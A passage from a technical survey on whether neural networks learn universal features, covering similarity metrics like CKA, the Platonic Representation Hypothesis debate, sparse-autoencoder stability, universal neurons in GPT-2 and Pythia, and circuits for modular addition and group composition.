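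Neither method handles splitting well, in which one SAE uses a single latent for something that another SAE divides among several. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealized model, a latent that splits into two equal parts has an activation similarity of only 0.71 with each part, and one that splits into four has 0.5. They propose spreading a latent's weight across several counterparts instead of matching it to only one.

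Pairing features needs its own baseline because an algorithm that looks for the best overall assignment will find similar-looking pairs even in noise. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which compares features extracted from Reddit posts by different methods, shuffles each feature's activations across the posts, runs the complete matching procedure on the shuffled data, and repeats this many times. A pair from the real data counts only if its similarity exceeds a high percentile of the similarities among matches in the shuffled data.

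### Scores for whole representations

Whole-space scores avoid pairing altogether by comparing how two networks arrange the same set of inputs. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $R$ and $R'$ are tables with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and each column has an average of zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F},$$

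where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and reordering the neurons or rotating the space does not affect it. An alternative, mutual nearest neighbours, takes each input, finds the $k$ inputs that each network places closest to it, and reports the average fraction that the two lists share.

These scores have very different chance levels. For two tables of unrelated random numbers with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for layers 128 neurons wide and 0.8 for layers 4,096 wide. Real activations are not independent noise, so the exact figures will differ, but wider networks could appear more alike simply because they are wider. Neighbour agreement with $k$ neighbours has an expected chance score of $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among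 1,024 inputs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These chance levels became important in a dispute about whether large models are converging. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. If they are right, interpretability researchers have some reason to expect more capable models to share more of their mechanisms.

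Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size distorted the evidence in two ways. Wider layers raise the chance level of scores like CKA. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and studies usually report the highest-scoring pair, so the reported score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows.

They correct the score by randomly shuffling which caption goes with which image, recalculating every layer comparison and recording the new maximum. After many repetitions, they choose a threshold $\tau$ that the shuffled maximum exceeds only 5% of the time. They then convert the observed score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

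Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend towards global convergence largely disappeared. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on a common global arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

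*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour agreement is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, which counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees. A network's minimum spanning tree is the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 inputs with the least total length. Agreement between the trees survived calibration for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, much as neighbour agreement did.

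They then required the lengths of shared links to match across networks as well. When a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's weight to about a third, the local measure fell to 39% of its original value and the global one to 35%. When a 1% mismatch had the same effect, both fell below 6%. The trend with model size also weakened. This suggests that, at both the local and global scales, models are much more alike in which inputs they group together than in the distances between those inputs.

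The local and global results are less independent than they look, because each input's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, and such links make up at least half of the tree. Networks that agree on nearest neighbours will therefore share much of the tree. The paper acknowledges that the tree captures only one form of global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the trend's disappearance does not settle whether models converge globally.

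Even the neighbour result may show only coarse agreement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that in a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. They kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the collection to 15 million. The share of neighbours that one vision model and one language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still above chance. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed stable under the same kind of enlargement. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

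Some critics think the hypothesis is not yet definite enough to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess its truth without first specifying which objects to compare and which differences to ignore. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling partly addresses this concern by showing how much agreement to expect by chance, but it cannot show whether networks agree because they represent the same reality or because people photograph and caption things in similar ways.

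### The sameness a component needs

A mechanism that stands in for a standard component has to match in function and in its relation to other parts. A researcher who identifies the mechanism in a new network should be able to say which inputs activate it, over what range, and what removing it will change downstream. Position and timing can help locate it. Differences in its exact weights do not matter if they leave its behaviour within that range unchanged, just as it does not matter whether a resistor contains carbon or metal if it behaves the same. Of the measures above, causal similarity comes closest to this standard because it includes an effect on the output.

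Two networks with similar overall representations may not even behave alike. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied image classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. On ImageNet, more robust classifiers had more similar representations by four measures, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into a label, and found that retraining this layer increased agreement. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show mathematically that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar function in two-layer linear networks.

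*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But it defines representations as similar when they are equally useful for reconstructing the input, which makes them equally useful for any task that depends only on the input. This establishes what some later layer could extract, but predicting a particular network requires knowing what its own later layers actually extract.

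A score computed over the whole activation space can also miss the mechanism of interest. Suppose two networks have activations that vary equally along 1,000 independent directions and match perfectly on 999 of them. On the last direction, one network represents whether a request is harmful, while the other has only noise. With enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible, their linear CKA is 0.999. Someone who relied on that score would wrongly expect the second network to have a harmful-request feature to build on.

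## Which features and neurons recur across networks

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two similar experiments. In one, they train a language model twice from different seeds, train an SAE on each model and compare the dictionaries. In the other, they train two SAEs from different seeds on a single model and compare those. Only the first experiment tests universality. In the second, the model's features stay the same, so any disagreement between the dictionaries comes from the SAEs.

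Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used the same method to compare features across seeds and across architectures. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 24,576 latents on every layer of Pythia-160M, a small transformer. For each latent, they then searched another set of SAEs for the latent whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens of web text. The best correlation averaged 0.81 when the other SAEs were trained on the same model, 0.76 when they were trained on a Pythia model with a different seed, and 0.74 when they were trained on Mamba, a language model of similar size that has no attention heads.

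If SAE training were perfectly stable, SAEs trained separately on the same model would score 1. Retraining the SAEs lowered the score by 0.19, retraining the model lowered it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by another 0.02. These effects may not be strictly additive, but most of the apparent disagreement between Pythia and Mamba already appeared when only the SAEs were retrained.

### Universal neurons

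Neurons can be compared without training a second network to find them, because they are part of the architecture. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed, since they expected larger differences between models to reduce universality further. Even so, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed their threshold of 0.5 for excess correlation. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

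"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" suggests that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but leaves the question open. Size cannot fully explain how common they are, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

The universal neurons tend to be off most of the time and occasionally strongly active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Most have a clear interpretation. The table lists kinds that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers numbered from 0.

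| Kind of neuron | What it responds to or does | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Fires on one word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Fires according to how far into the text a token is | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous-token | Fires if, for example, the token before contains a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Fires on negation, plurals or particular verb forms | Throughout |
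| Prediction | Raises the probability of a group of tokens, such as years | Second half |
| Suppression | Lowers the probability of such a group | Last few layers |

Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that fires on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to topics, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada. Many of the 1,253 universal neurons are near-duplicates, including 105 that respond to the start of a text, so together they detect far fewer distinct features.

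Correlation cannot show what a neuron does to the output, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested some neurons by intervening on them. One neuron in the last layer barely affects which next tokens the model ranks highest, but forcing its activation up made the model's predictions less certain. They found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small with a stronger effect.

The arrangement of prediction and suppression neurons across layers recurs more reliably than most individual neurons do. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become common about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Someone studying another transformer of this type could reasonably look for suppression neurons in the last layers, but wouldn't know in advance which neurons they would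 be.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tracks universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% at 100,000 steps to 5.56% at 200,000 and 5.71% at 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The share depends much more on the threshold than on the stage of training. At 300,000 steps it is 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. Because the earliest checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, the experiment cannot show when these neurons first form.

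Setting the outputs of the universal neurons to zero substantially changed the models' predictions, and the first-layer neurons had by far the largest effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early single-token neurons add to the model's initial encoding of each word, which would explain this result.

More surprisingly, zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, changed GPT-2's predictions very little. This suggests that GPT-2 hardly needs most of its neurons, which is unexpected because training penalized large weights and should have shrunk neurons that did nothing useful. The result needs replication before anyone concludes that GPT-2 relies almost entirely on its universal neurons.

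### Features matched across models

The low share of universal neurons might mean that networks have little in common, or only that they spread the same features over different combinations of neurons. SAEs offer a way to tell. Wang and colleagues found that more than 30% of Pythia's SAE latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, whereas neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity. Partners also tended to lie at the same relative depth. A latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers typically had its partner around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

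The neuron comparison shows that SAEs are the better tool, but it does not show how closely latents would resemble each other by chance, given that each had 589,824 possible matches in Mamba.

The latents that matched best, with correlations near 1, were also the simplest, typically firing on a single token such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same data. A latent for the word "the" requires only that a network preserve the identity of its current token. Even a network with random weights can do that, and earlier researchers have found interpretable single-token latents in such networks. Many of the near-perfect matches may therefore reflect the shared input more than anything the two networks learned.

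More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In some of these pairs, both latents respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate the complexity of each latent, and complex latents matched less well in both Mamba and the retrained Pythia. This relation was weaker between two sets of SAEs on the same model. This suggests that complex features themselves vary more between networks, because unstable SAEs alone should have produced an equally strong relation in all three comparisons.

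Two networks could also have the same features but arrange them differently. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether features that are close together in one model, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" might be, are also close together in another. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated best with its own, then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required the two latents to share a keyword among their five most activating tokens, and kept only one-to-one pairs.

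They then compared the arrangements with two scores that ignore rotation. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the minor directions of each space and measures how well the rest can line up. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the low RSA score means the models agree much less on exact distances, as You and colleagues found when comparing how models arrange inputs.

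Small groups of related latents also aligned between models. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. Some groups did not clearly align. In two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

All these scores cover only the pairs of latents that survived filtering, typically about 20% of them and only 7% for two versions of Llama 3. Filtering removed bad pairings, but it may also have removed real differences between the models. The results are good evidence that the models share some features, but Lan and colleagues explicitly do not claim that whole dictionaries match.

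SAEs on Pythia-70M showed very little similarity to SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights. This suggests that the similarity scores depend on what training does to a network and not just on patterns in the text.

Measured similarity depends heavily on the quality of the SAEs. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs per layer on Pythia-70M from different seeds, using only 100 million tokens, about 1% of what the best available SAEs for that model were trained on. Although both sets described the same network, their SVCCA scores for matching layers averaged 0.376. Poorly trained SAEs on one network can therefore score as less similar than good SAEs on two different networks. Training dictionaries jointly on several models removes the need to match latents afterwards, but it builds in some of the sharing that researchers want to test.

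### How far SAEs agree about one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an SAE learns depend on its starting weights. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only those weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They paired latents across SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

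SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs raised the shared fraction slowly. With nine on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The experiment involved only one Llama, so the 30% does not measure what share of its features are universal, or whether a second Llama would have the same ones. It does limit what comparing two Llamas with such SAEs could show, since a feature that both networks have could easily appear in only one of the dictionaries.

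Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionaries larger or let more latents be active at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. It was also higher for standard SAEs than for the newer TopK type, which fixes the number of active latents instead of penalizing the use of many.

Unshared latents were often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A short description predicted its activations well, but the latent had no good match in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the network uses.

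*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each latent was to reappear. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the figures for Pythia and Llama, but the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 latents, and only the decoder directions had to match. Latents also varied widely, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs and about 10% in at most 5%.

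The stable latents matter more to the network's ordinary predictions. Because they fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, the experiment removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Unstable latents more often respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

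The unstable latents may be noise, or they may arise because two SAEs can find the same region of activation space but divide it along different directions. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field correctly even if one measured distances north and east and the other measured northeast and southeast.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, while the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. A catalogue might therefore be able to list the subspace that unstable latents share, even if it cannot list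 the individual latents.

However, this region is much less specific than the plane in the artificial example. By one measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 span about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, about 60% of any direction's squared length. According to the paper, some unstable latents may arise in other ways.

With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Standard SAEs reduced the share to 0.3%, but their reconstructions explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs.

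Stability is nevertheless a useful check. When the experiment used a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatically generated descriptions of latents could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

### The atomic theory of features

Dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different features even if the network has a single correct set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that such a set exists and that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, recover different parts of it. They call the features in this set atoms.

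They begin by assuming that a network represents each input $x$ as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, which is never negative. The total number of atoms $M$ can be enormous, but at most $K$ are active on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that one can work out the strengths from $f(x)$. Finally, the inputs must be rich, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths.

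Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary of atoms is the only efficient one. Any dictionary of the same size that describes every input exactly with at most $K$ entries contains the same atoms, possibly in a different order. No dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ entries per input, and a dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least $2K$ of them for some inputs.

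In their example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need that word and another meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more useful.

The theorem does not show that real networks satisfy the assumptions. Peng and colleagues even acknowledge that so strong a conclusion could be a reason to doubt them. It also concerns exact descriptions, whereas a real SAE has too few entries and leaves some of the activations unexplained. They therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest of these shares. A good dictionary with $m$ entries is guaranteed to recover, approximately, every atom for which

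$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to be among the $m$ commonest. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

This result requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, since no method could separate two that always appear together. It also requires the SAE to allow the right number of active entries, which nobody knows in advance.

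The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundredth as frequent as the most common, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary 32 times as large is then guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many atoms. SAEs recovered a much larger share than this in simulations, so the true limit may be less severe.

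Peng and colleagues tested the theory on a model from Google's Gemini family and on Nvidia's Nemotron, both embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers that a search engine can compare with the lists for other texts. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on these lists. If small SAEs recover the most common features, larger ones should contain them too. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

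This is compatible with the instability in large SAEs. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of a 131,072-latent dictionary. Most of the large dictionary could therefore still vary from seed to seed.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Across five sets of training texts, between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and at most 15% of its directions matched. So similarity between the datasets does not by itself produce this much overlap. But PCA is a weak baseline here, because a small change in the data can rotate its directions.

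The theory's third prediction is that broad features that seem to vanish as dictionaries grow should return in dictionaries large enough to hold both them and their narrower versions. For example, a small SAE might have a latent for words beginning with "a", which a medium-sized one replaces with separate latents for "ab", "ap" and so on. Peng and colleagues found cases in which the broad latent returned in a larger dictionary. The temporary loss no longer occurred when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so an overly strict limit on active latents may have caused it.

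All these tests compare SAEs on the same network, and the uniqueness theorem also concerns one network at a time. Universality would require a further hypothesis. Peng and colleagues also propose that different networks have the same atoms but assign them different directions. The relevant evidence is a comparison between their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs. About 11,000 latents (8% of each dictionary) matched with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 matched at 0.5. The shared features include trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities.

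The theory is promising, but it still needs testing on the residual streams of models that generate text, which Peng and colleagues name as the next step. Unlike an embedding, a residual stream has to carry intermediate results for later layers to use, and these experiments do not show that such results also decompose into atoms.

### Common and rare features in a catalogue

A catalogue of recurring features could already include those for individual tokens, letters, positions in the text and basic grammar, along with groups of late-layer neurons that promote or suppress particular outputs. Features for topics such as medicine or the calendar are also good candidates. An entry would describe which inputs activate the feature and roughly how deep in the network it appears, but could not give its neuron number or direction in a new model.

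For complex features, the catalogue entry would also need a wide tolerance. If two latents have a correlation of 0.5, one accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A user would know what the feature is about but would often misjudge how strongly it responds to a given sentence.

Rare features are harder to include in these comparisons, and some of them may matter most for safety. For example, a feature that is active when a model deceives its user might rarely be active in ordinary web text. If it were active on one token in a million, we would expect it to occur 100 times in the text that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare neurons, but only once in the sample used by Wang and colleagues. The 22,500 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for their Gemma comparisons would have about a 2% chance of containing it. Comparisons on samples this small could not reliably match such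 a feature even if every network had it.

The evidence on whether rare features recur is mixed. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fire less often than the stable ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents appeared in only one SAE, although many other unshared latents fired quite often. Wang and colleagues warn that SAEs may miss rare features and that these might differ between models. But the features that Gemini and Nemotron share include one for species of milkvetch, a plant that presumably appears in few texts.

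The masking experiment in GPT-2 measured how much unstable latents affect the prediction of ordinary text on average. A latent that matters greatly in one conversation out of a million would barely change that average, so the experiment does not show that unstable latents are safe to ignore.

The recovery principle suggests a remedy, because how often a feature appears depends on the data. A feature that is rare in web text is common in a dataset chosen to evoke it, and an SAE trained on that dataset should recover it sooner. This would explain why, in the work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, SAEs usually had a good latent for refusing harmful requests only after training on chat data. But this works only for features that researchers already suspect and know how to evoke.

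Refusal seems to recur widely. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions controlling it in 13 models. But developers train chat models to refuse, which makes refusal common and gives the models a shared reason to represent it. Deception may not be common, and models may have no shared reason to represent it. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in a new model cannot conclude that the model lacks the feature, because a larger SAE, or one trained on more deceptive text, might have found it.

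## Different solutions to the same task in small networks

Researchers can rarely be certain that neurons or latents in different language models are the same. Small networks trained on arithmetic remove much of this doubt. A network that adds two numbers below 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test all of them, and it has few enough weights that they can try to work out the whole calculation from them. Mathematicians also understand these tasks well, which gives researchers a list of possible solutions to check against.

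### Adding hours on a dial

The most popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at some limit $p$. On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 is 2. Networks that learn this task usually place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, except that going up by one may mean moving $k$ places round the circle instead of one. The number $k$ is the frequency. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

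$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. The table shows the scores for 9 + 5 at two frequencies. With $k=1$ each hour is 30 degrees, and with $k=5$ it is 150 degrees.

| Candidate answer | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=5$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
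| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A network with only the first frequency and a network with only the second would both answer 2, using the same method but with no frequency in common. In a network with both frequencies, the best wrong answer would be a full point behind instead of 0.13, which is a much safer margin.

Networks trained to add modulo 113 can also differ in which of the 56 available frequencies they use. Chughtai and colleagues list one network that used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another, trained from a different seed, that used 43, 49, 52 and 53. If the frequencies were random, two such networks would have none in common about 80% of the time.

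The random seed seems to determine very early which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves, under idealized assumptions, that the frequencies within a neuron develop independently and never overtake one another, so one can calculate from the starting weights which frequency will dominate. Knowing the architecture and the task is not enough to predict this, though also knowing the seed might be.

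The variation also depends on the architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned encoding of the numbers acquire every available frequency, so the set of frequencies is the same for every seed. Adding a learned encoding or another layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful. The paper does not explain why, but it proves that a handful is enough. With 59 numbers, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. With 5,900 numbers, eight frequencies are enough for the same result.

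### One recipe for many groups

Adding hours is a special case of composition in a group, which is a collection of actions that one can perform in succession and undo. Examples of composition include turning a dial by 9 hours and then by 5, or shuffling five cards twice. The group of five-card shuffles has 120 members.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed a method that covers all finite groups. It replaces each action $a$ with a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing their actions in succession. Such an assignment is called a representation, and every finite group has a finite list of basic ones. For a dial, the basic representations are essentially rotations, one for each frequency. The network multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes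 $c$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, because the actions then cancel out. For a dial, the trace is twice the cosine score above.

They examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. Every network appeared to follow the recipe, but the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order, so the researchers favoured weak universality. Another 50 networks were trained on shuffles of five cards. The two representations they learned most often were the "sign", which records whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. None learned the six-dimensional representation.

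Some representations were much more likely than others, so the choice was not completely arbitrary. But Chughtai and colleagues could not explain the pattern. They had expected representations with fewer dimensions to be more common, and this was only roughly true. For example, the standard representation was much more common than another with the same number of dimensions.

### A rival account of the same networks

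In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for shuffles of five and six cards but reached a different conclusion about how the networks solve the task. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign, where the matrices are just 1 and −1.

They argued instead that most neurons test for membership of a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all shuffles that send a particular card to a particular place. Suppose a neuron tests whether two shuffles together send card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves the card in some place to place 5. The combined shuffle sends card 1 to place 5 exactly when those two places are the same. The neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the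 second shuffle's value from the first's. A result of zero means the places match. Because the neuron also outputs zero when the result is negative, the network needs other neurons to rule out false matches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, identify any shuffle of five cards.

In 126 of 128 networks trained on five cards, removing every neuron that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also replaced the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value, which makes each neuron a better test for zero, and the networks' error fell further. The matrix account does not predict this drop.

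Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits the coset account. A neuron that is constant on cosets will also look as if it specializes in a few representations, and counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives a score that correlates with the trace. Researchers drew different conclusions from the same patterns even though they had complete access to these tiny networks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how they combine. In the paper's account, each circuit contains a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, and the circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. A single neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions.

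This explains why some representations are more popular than others. The smallest suitable set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a circuit needs at least 25 neurons. For the less common representation of the same dimension, the smallest set has ten vectors, so a circuit needs at least 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set reproduces the order of popularity that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

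Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations more strictly than earlier researchers had. They wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than running it on every input. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. They could prove nothing for about half, and many of those networks turned out to depart from the proposed structure. The coset explanation yielded no useful guarantee for any network, though they note that their method of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

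*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, but they claim only to have taken a step towards unification and to understand roughly half the networks they examined. The other half may use imperfect versions of the same circuit, since some had higher error and seemed to have stopped at a poor solution. Nobody has shown this for all of them, though.

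### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Both start by placing the numbers on circles. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles to get a third point on the circle, which requires multiplication that attention can supply. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. It needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

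The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| Q_{\text{clock}}.$$

For 9 + 5 on a dial with $k=1$, the extra factor is 0.5, so every score halves and 2 still has the highest. But 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and the factor is zero. Every candidate then gets the same score, and the pizza algorithm can't identify the right answer. Trained networks reduce this weakness by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

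Two measurements distinguish the pizza and clock algorithms. One is whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should in a pizza. The other, distance irrelevance, is low if the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. It was 0.17 in a typical pizza network and 0.85 in a typical clock network. Gradually replacing learned attention with uniform attention could turn networks that would have become clocks into pizzas. Wider networks needed more learned attention to become clocks.

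Two later papers by overlapping teams argue that these are versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the shared strategy as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers. For example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number below 91. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the answer is the number that groups from different circles have in common. The paper found that first-layer neurons in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks have nearly the same form, a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$.

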